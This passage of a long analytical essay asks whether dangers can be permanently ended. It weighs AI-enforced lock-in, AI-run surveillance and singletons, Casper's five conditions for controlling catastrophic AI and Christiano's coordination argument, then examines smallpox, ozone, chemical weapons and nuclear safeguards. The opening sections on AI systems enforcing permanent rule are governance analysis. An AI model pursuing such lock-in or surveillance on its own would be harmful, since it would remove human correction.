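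Finally, enforcement requires the institution to start with military and economic dominance. AI systems then do every task on which its survival depends, so that no strike or mutiny can bring it down. The institution watches for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and for anyone leaving for space to start one. In the most thorough version, a separate AI system watches each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world output. They expect the cost to become affordable because the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If those rates continued and world output stayed the same, the cost would fall to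 1 per cent of output in about 12 to 37 years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

MacAskill applies the same mechanism to a constitution. A dominant power aligns an AGI to it, builds all police and military machines to obey it, stores copies of the AGI in many places, and reloads the original to check its successors. He compares reloading it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton when the US Supreme Court has a question. Two rival countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI had the treaty as its goal. To do that, people would have to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill considers possible in principle.

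The arrangement need not be perfect at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that can hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. If each term carries a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government is more likely than not to last over 80,000 years, because the terms keep doubling while the risk per term stays the same. It still falls eventually, because its yearly risk of failure declines only in inverse proportion to its time in power, which is too slow to give it any chance of lasting forever.

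Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no convincing objection but can't rule out every source of change. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting everything stagnate. They also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one unless catastrophe comes first. If the yearly chances of a stable state and of catastrophe are constant and equal, the stable state comes first half the time.

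This third proposal also looks like management under the three tests, because the danger returns if the machines stop. But human neglect could not bring it back, as it could with every dyke and inspectorate so far. Whether the problem counts as closed depends on whether a machine is somebody who has to keep working, but that matters less than whether the machine would keep working.

### Five conditions at once

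Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who in 2025 came to describe AI safety as an institutional challenge without end, had earlier set out what a permanent solution would require. In 2022 he listed five requirements for the institutions, human or artificial, that control AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe:

- Exclusivity: people who would cause havoc with the technology can't get hold of it.
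- Benevolence: those in control aim at a good and lasting future, and have no evil or short-sighted goals.
- Stability: nobody overthrows the arrangement, and it doesn't decay into a worse one.
- Alignment: the AI systems do not themselves cause major harm.
- Resilience: the institutions can respond to disasters and survive them.

He was less strict about resilience, which he described as very good to have if something does go wrong. He had some hope for exclusivity, since the first companies in a field such as internet search can be hard to dislodge. He had little hope for benevolence, beyond a tenuous one that great power might make its holders more generous.

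If the five conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A complete solution to alignment would raise this only to 41 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of overall success, each condition would need about a 98 per cent chance of holding. Casper concluded that technical work on alignment, which attracts many researchers, addresses only one part of the problem, and that much of the rest is a matter of governance.

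The five conditions are probably not independent. Exclusive control helps stability because outsiders have fewer means to rebel, and a team careful enough to solve alignment may also prepare well for disasters. Such links would raise the figure above 33 per cent. Other links would lower it. Exclusive control leaves fewer people able to object when those in charge behave badly, so it may make benevolence less likely, and a benevolent government may refuse to use the methods that would keep it in power. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if the conditions always failed together, and zero if exactly one condition, not necessarily the same one, failed in every case.

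The figure for stability also has to be for a stated period. An arrangement with an 80 per cent chance of lasting through each century has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The other conditions have to last as well, since a government that is benevolent when it takes power can be cruel two successions later.

### Buying time for coordination

If a permanent solution is this demanding, solving one danger may still be worthwhile because it leaves time to work on the rest. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this about AI in *Handling destructive technology* (2016). He judged work on controlling AI to be high-impact, even though he accepted that solving the problem only delays the inevitable, because other destructive technologies will follow and the world will need to coordinate to handle them. He reasoned that a world that had already learned to coordinate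 would not need the technical solution, since it could stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and that if the world never learned, some later technology would destroy it anyway.

In a discussion with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Christiano explained why with a simple model. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology. If AI were the last such danger, solving it would raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 − P1. With more dangers to come, solving it helps only if the world learns to coordinate between AI and the next one, so the gain is P2 − P1. Christiano thought this second gain was at least half as large as the first. If P1 is 20 per cent and P2 is 60 per cent, for example, the later dangers cut the gain from 80 percentage points to 40.

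His estimate implies that a world that has not learned to coordinate before AI has at least an even chance of learning to do so between AI and the next danger. He expected political change to continue during that time, with more of it the later the next danger came. He also believed that AI would make coordination easier, for example through cheaper monitoring of agreements.

Dai found the estimate very high. He read Christiano's article as arguing only that AI might help coordination as much as it helped people create destructive technology. That is a reason to expect a close race, but it doesn't show that coordination wins half the time. He also warned that aligned AI systems might have to wait while humans slowly settled hard philosophical questions, such as how a system could safely improve itself or merge with another. Nearly everyone has a reason to join a pact against a weapon that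 could destroy them all, but unaligned systems would gain from refusing to wait. Another participant replied that unaligned systems might have equally hard questions to answer about their own goals.

The disagreement matters a lot when there are many dangers in a row. Suppose people have just solved one and have a 50 per cent chance of learning to coordinate before the next. If they don't learn in time, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding a technical solution to that one too, which gives them another interval in which to learn. If these chances stay the same each time, they have an 83 per cent chance of eventually coordinating. If the chance of learning to coordinate in each interval is only 10 per cent, that figure falls to 36 per cent, and technical solutions mostly postpone the catastrophe.

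Christiano also described how coordination might work without making everyone wear a camera. An agency would have exclusive control of all technology invented after a certain date, much as a modern state has a near-monopoly on violence. To keep powerful computers out of other hands, it would guard data centres, chip factories and the advanced manufacturing that supplies them. A rival industry would need hundreds of people working together, and states already watch criminal groups of that size. Readers objected that nobody could remove such an agency from power, and that similar controls had not kept nuclear weapons from North Korea. Christiano answered that he was describing a possible world, not recommending it, and that nuclear controls had stopped most countries, if not all. His scheme works best for technologies that need large factories, and would not stop someone from building the bomb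 made of glass, metal and a battery.

### When the mistake is permanent too

Bostrom himself raises the objection that a singleton able to keep a danger away for ever could also make a bad decision permanent. When a state adopts a ruinous policy today, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and new ideas from abroad or the example of a more successful neighbour may encourage reform. A bad singleton would lose all these corrections because there would be no other states to provide them.

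MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. Death has limited every tyrant's reign so far, but it might not limit rulers who could extend their lives or copy their minds. They could also design later generations to approve of them, and would then have little need for secret police.

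A society could make a permanent mistake without a tyrant imposing it. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, quotes Ord's account of a desired dystopia, in which people are misguided in wanting the world they have, which falls far short of what they could have achieved. If the most powerful governments of 1700 had been able to make a constitution permanent, they would probably have written slavery and the persecution of religious minorities into it, and many of the drafters would have had a clear conscience. People today have no good reason to think they are the first generation free of such errors.

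Those who favour closure have several answers. Bostrom notes that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would preserve some of the old corrections. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Machines would prevent coups and invasions but carry out the result of an election. They also argue that some stability may be necessary to keep the future open, because otherwise somebody else may lock in worse values first. This last point is strong if technology does make permanent rule possible, because refusing to build lasting institutions would not protect against a group willing to build them.

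A more modest proposal would make only a few prohibitions permanent and leave everything else to later generations. Finnveden and colleagues mention a ban on weapons powerful enough to cause the collapse of civilisation, since many groups who agree on little else would agree that nobody should ever use one. The ban would need less precision than a full constitution, because an AI system enforcing it could get some borderline cases wrong and still be effective, as long as it stopped every flagrant use and rarely interfered with normal life.

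A short list of permanent bans limits how many mistakes can become permanent, but it needs nearly the same inspection and enforcement as a long one. Inspectors who can find every secret weapons laboratory can also find every secret printing press, and an authority strong enough to enforce one ban worldwide could probably enforce others. MacAskill warns that a world that first commits only to minimal moral norms could slide into a much more thorough lock-in. The list also can't name weapons that nobody has invented. A clause against "any device that could kill a tenth of humanity" would cover them, but whoever decided which research it covered would have great power over science.

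Founders could guard against their own errors by letting later generations amend the ban, but this brings back a recurring risk. Suppose each generation reviews the ban once, every 25 years, with a 1 per cent chance of lifting it by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 4 per cent over a century and 33 per cent over a thousand years. Lifting the ban is not itself a catastrophe, and the next generation might restore it in time. But a ban that people can lift stays in force only while enough of them remember what it is for, so somebody has to keep teaching them.

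## Which dangers have been closed, and what work remained?

Nobody has yet created a world authority that cannot fall or a constitution that machines enforce, so evidence about permanent solutions must come from smaller successes. Three are the strongest candidates. Health workers stopped the spread of smallpox in 1977. Governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2023 the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile of chemical weapons, finished destroying it. All three successes still need people to maintain them, though the work differs a good deal.

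### Smallpox

Smallpox, which is caused by the variola virus, killed about three in ten people who caught its severe form. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, there were 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last person to catch smallpox outside a laboratory was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. No natural case has occurred since, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), a report by scientific advisers to the US government.

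The biology of the virus made this possible. Variola lived only in people, so it could not return from animals once the last chain of human infection broke. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, so vaccinating every person would not eradicate it. Smallpox was also easy to recognise. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, which villagers could identify from a picture card, and patients passed it on mainly after they were visibly ill. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, which is one reason it has been harder to eradicate.

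The smallpox vaccine was well suited to an eradication campaign. When freeze-dried, it kept for weeks in tropical heat without a refrigerator, and one dose protected for years. A health worker could learn in a few minutes to give it with a forked needle. It also left a scar, so inspectors could check who had received it.

These features allowed the campaign to rely less on vaccinating whole populations. Teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. People fall ill about 12 days after catching the virus, and vaccination in the first few days usually prevents the disease or makes it milder, so a quick team could keep an outbreak from spreading. The American doctor William Foege and his colleagues used this method in eastern Nigeria in 1966, when they were short of vaccine, and stopped transmission there before mass vaccination was complete.

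Fenner and colleagues, in WHO's official history of the smallpox eradication campaign (1988), put the campaign's cost from 1967 to 1979 at about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. They estimated that smallpox had been costing the world more than $1 billion a year, so the campaign paid for itself within months of finishing. Countries then stopped routine smallpox vaccination and have saved that expense every year since.

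In August 1978, ten months after Maalin fell ill, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus, and she died in September. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a ventilation duct, but a court that heard the evidence was not persuaded, and nobody has established the route. WHO had already been pressing laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and Parker's death made this easier. About 75 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s, but by 1984 only two official collections remained.

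Live variola virus, which causes smallpox, is kept at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee with members from every WHO region oversees all research with the live virus and the safety inspections of both sites. The inspections take place every two years, and WHO inspectors were last in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026.

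Inspectors can only check collections that somebody knows about. In 2014, workers clearing a cold room on a US government research campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. CDC scientists tested them and found live virus in two. The official system was supposed to cover every sample, but these had remained outside it for more than thirty years.

WHO first planned to destroy the last two collections of smallpox virus in 1993. The journalist Grant reports in *WHO punts on smallpox* that it postponed this under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted the virus for research in case the disease came back. The World Health Assembly set new dates during the 1990s and let them pass. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting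 an end date. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a campaign group that has repeatedly called for destruction, noted before the 2024 Assembly that members had kept deferring it and authorising research. Scientists who want to keep the virus say the research is unfinished. Grant reports in *Researchers* that Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues made this argument.

The argument for destroying the remaining smallpox samples was that nobody could release a virus that nobody had, so an accident like the one in Birmingham could not happen again. That argument became weaker in 2018, when researchers published the synthesis of a related virus. Destroying the official collections would still remove the risk of an accident or theft at two sites, but it would no longer put smallpox permanently out of reach. The same advance weakens one argument for keeping the samples, since a government that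 destroyed them would not necessarily be giving up the virus. The National Academies likewise contrasted the two official collections with progress in genetic technology. Smallpox meets two of the three tests of a closed problem, because it is gone from nature and ending vaccination won't bring it back. But nobody can be sure any more that it meets the third, which is that bringing it back would take a large and visible effort.

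Eradication has also made any return of smallpox more dangerous. In 1967 much of the world's population was immune through vaccination or past infection, but most people alive today were born after routine vaccination ended. *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, describes experts' concern that the United States could not assemble enough tests, vaccines and treatments in time. Only selected US laboratories can test for variola, and the CDC has to confirm the result. The National Academies warn that this could slow testing in a larger outbreak, because the system is meant to detect the first few cases. The remaining work is far smaller than vaccinating everyone, but it must continue indefinitely.

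### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans, foams and refrigerators, drift up to this height, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it.

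The protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes. It defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

so officials can count at factories and ports and have no need to visit every refrigerator. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later meetings turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

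Other rules gave countries reasons to join and to comply. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers and customers. This solved much of the free-rider problem that Thorstad raises about safety as a global public good. Since the early 1990s, developed countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. At least every four years, three expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the technology tell members whether the limits are adequate and which substitutes are ready.

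The members can also tighten the limits quickly. They can change the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of both the developed and the developing countries present. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Because the limits were easy to tighten later, governments could start in 1987 with limits that scientists thought too weak.

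Members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The members therefore agreed in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016 to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

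#### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was a main ingredient in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and its concentration in the air was falling steadily. Old foams and appliances still held a large "bank" of the gas, which leaked out slowly.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen to about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, above their average for 2002 to 2012. They suspected new production, because leaks from old foam could not easily explain a sudden rise. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who said they were using CFC-11.

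Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in 2019. They combined wind models with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two island stations often downwind of China. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. No station was well placed to show where the rest came from.

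The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level. Some of the illegal gas is still in foam, and Montzka's group estimated that the world's bank of stored gas had grown by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Montzka says that a substantial increase in the bank would delay recovery by a few more years.

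The episode is good evidence that the treaty can correct a violation. But factories in a country that had reported its phase-out complete were able to start using a banned chemical again, and they continued for about five years before anyone published the evidence.

#### When the layer will recover

The ozone layer recovers over decades as old ozone-depleting chemicals break down. If current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The most recent estimate, made by researchers in November 2026, puts the Antarctic hole's recovery in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of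 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to a strong and persistent polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) explains, in describing the measurements at the South Pole, that scientists need long, unbroken records to detect recovery despite this variation.

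Legal emissions could also delay recovery. The protocol exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the feedstock would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their finding that about 3.6 per cent now escapes and that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover 7 years late (range 6 to 11), in about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, so their measure evidently differs from the one behind WMO's date of 2040.

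Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing. When the members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas whose measured emissions exceed what countries report, and agreed on more research and voluntary data sharing. They gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million. The Ozone Secretariat considers the new sum adequate, though the EIA had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

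### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Many countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation, and the largest stockpiles came later, during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans development, production and possession as well as use. It has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

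Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, and the convention allowed an extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent. The job took longer than planned, but it had a clear end, because inspectors could count the munitions, watch workers take them apart, and tell when none were left. Governments were also more willing to give up gas than most are to give up nuclear weapons, because armies had come to see limited military value in a weapon that shifts with the wind and does little harm to well-equipped troops.

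A state can give up its declared stockpile and still have chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, and gave it up for destruction. Chemical attacks continued, and OPCW inspectors came to doubt that the declaration was complete. They could do little about it while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled their access.

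A year after Assad fell in December 2024, the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. The OPCW plans to visit them all, although mines make some dangerous. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, and in early November they found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The new government has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

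Small chemical attacks don't require a stockpile on the scale of the Cold War. The British government says Russian operatives used Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, in a 2018 attack in England that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use these agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. Russia denies breaking the convention. Britain also wants an investigation of unconfirmed reports of chemical attacks in Sudan. It believes the norm against chemical weapons is under more pressure than at any time since the convention was signed.

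Chemical weapons are hard to eliminate permanently because the materials used to make them have ordinary uses. Towns disinfect their water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and again in Syria. Other dangerous chemicals are used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. The OPCW therefore inspects civilian factories, and will have to do so for as long as there is a chemical industry. It also investigates alleged attacks and maintains its laboratories. In October 2026 the British government supported a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse toxins from living things (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

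Old chemical weapons are also still in the ground. Japan's army abandoned them in China at the end of the Second World War, and Japan is responsible for destroying them. The Chinese delegation says Japan has missed its deadline four times and may miss the next one, in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. China has a political interest in pressing the complaint. Even without the delays, finding and digging up weapons more than eighty years old would be slow.

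### Why detection stayed in service

| Danger | What people ended | What they still do |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | A disease in nature | Inspect two laboratories; keep tests, vaccine and treatments ready |
| Ozone depletion | Most of the source, through bans on production | Measure the air, license trade, pay for substitutes |
| Chemical weapons | The declared stockpiles | Inspect industry, search for hidden weapons, investigate attacks |

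In each case people ended something they could count or see, but the ability to bring it back survived. They still gained a great deal. Inspecting two laboratories is much easier than vaccinating the world, and a country with no stockpile can't quickly launch a large chemical attack. But none of the three is a closed problem in the strict sense. Smallpox comes closest, because nobody has to do anything to stop it spreading in nature. Chemical weapons are the furthest from closed, since some governments may still be using them.

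How easily people can detect a violation depends on the signs it produces. CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads around the world, so a few stations on remote islands and mountains can detect cheating on another continent. Smallpox causes a distinctive rash, but a doctor has to think of smallpox to recognize it, and few doctors working today have seen a case. A sealed chemical bomb in a Syrian warehouse produces no signs outside the building, so inspectors have to go inside, which usually requires permission from the government they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

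The faster a danger grows, the sooner monitoring has to detect it. The ozone layer could tolerate five years of illegal CFC-11 because the extra emissions were small beside those of the 1980s and the damage builds up slowly. A smallpox outbreak would have to be detected in far less than five months. If each patient infects four others and each round of infection takes two and a half weeks, one case leads to 64 new ones in the third round, seven or eight weeks later.

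Monitoring is also easy to cut after a success. The stations that detected the CFC-11 emissions had spent years recording a decline that everybody expected. A finance ministry could have closed several of them in 2011 to save money, and the harm would not have been visible for a while.

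## What have eighty years of managing nuclear weapons shown?

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, about nine of them, and its government offered to hand the whole technology to an international authority. The offer was meant to resolve the danger before a second country had the bomb, but it failed within months. Treaties, inspections and threats of retaliation developed in its place, and people have had to maintain them ever since.

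### The attempt to settle it at once

The plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, deputy to Secretary of State James Byrnes, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The U.S. State Department published their work in March 1946 as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

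The advisers doubted that inspection alone could work. Power station fuel and bomb material require the same mines and much of the same equipment to produce. Inspectors would have to follow every step of large national industries whose managers might want to deceive them, and few good scientists would accept a lifetime of police work.

They therefore divided nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as small research reactors. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who finds a national enrichment plant normally has to work out what it is for, but under this plan the plant itself would have been a violation. The authority would also have spread its plants among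 many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

The advisers also hoped to "denature" bomb material by mixing in other isotopes, so that nobody could make a weapon from it without first doing the difficult work of separating them. Secrecy kept the technical details out of the published plan, and readers overestimated how much protection denaturing offered. A group of scientists had to issue a clarification, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces.

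According to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the plan became official policy despite opponents in the government, including Byrnes, who did not want to give up a military advantage and distrusted the Soviet Union. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them.

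The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first and trust the Americans to disarm later. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying the existing ones before working out the controls, with the veto intact. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

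Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Baruch's position on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, and he seems very unlikely to have let foreigners own Soviet mines. A more tactful negotiator might also have failed to settle the order of steps, because a country with a lead wants controls in place before it disarms, while its rival wants it to disarm first.

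Even if the plan had succeeded, it would have required continuing management, because the authority would have had to run its mines and plants for as long as anyone wanted nuclear power.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for a more limited arrangement that left the nuclear industry under national control. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

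The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, these members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

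The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In May 1995 its members made it permanent, without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger reviews every five years, a promise to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Making the treaty permanent removed the risk that governments would fail to renew it. But countries without nuclear weapons lost their best leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the five recognized nuclear powers did not disarm.

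The decision did not make anyone's compliance permanent. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the test ban, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026) that "no treaty sustains itself" and that a treaty holds only because governments choose each year to keep to it.

### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

The checks that the IAEA carries out under the NPT are called safeguards. A government first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. The plant's operators keep accounts much as a bank does, and inspectors compare these with what they can weigh, sample and count. For each accounting period they calculate

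material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the discrepancy would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors ask whether the discrepancy is too big for those errors to explain. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

The agency's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month if the material is nearly ready to use in a weapon, and within about a year if it is low-enriched reactor fuel.

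Accounting works less well in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg (ten significant quantities) could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely more on cameras and on being present at the site.

The inspection system is small for what it covers. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year at over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days per facility.

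### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers there, and they discovered a large secret bomb programme. Some of the work had been going on at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. In June 1991, guards at a base near Falluja kept an inspection team out while trucks carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets, left by another gate. The team photographed the trucks, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

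Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program because they were checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. They counted the declared uranium, found it all there, and had little right to look in the building next door. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but only if it had a reason to suspect something.

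The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which can show that a room was used to enrich uranium even after the machines are gone. More than 140 countries have since brought the protocol into force.

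The reform is good evidence that a management system can be improved after it fails, but it took a war to reveal the failure. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, intended to stop it from being used for weapons, may have contributed to that failure. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid turned an indecisive Iraqi effort into a determined and secret one.

### What the system failed to prevent

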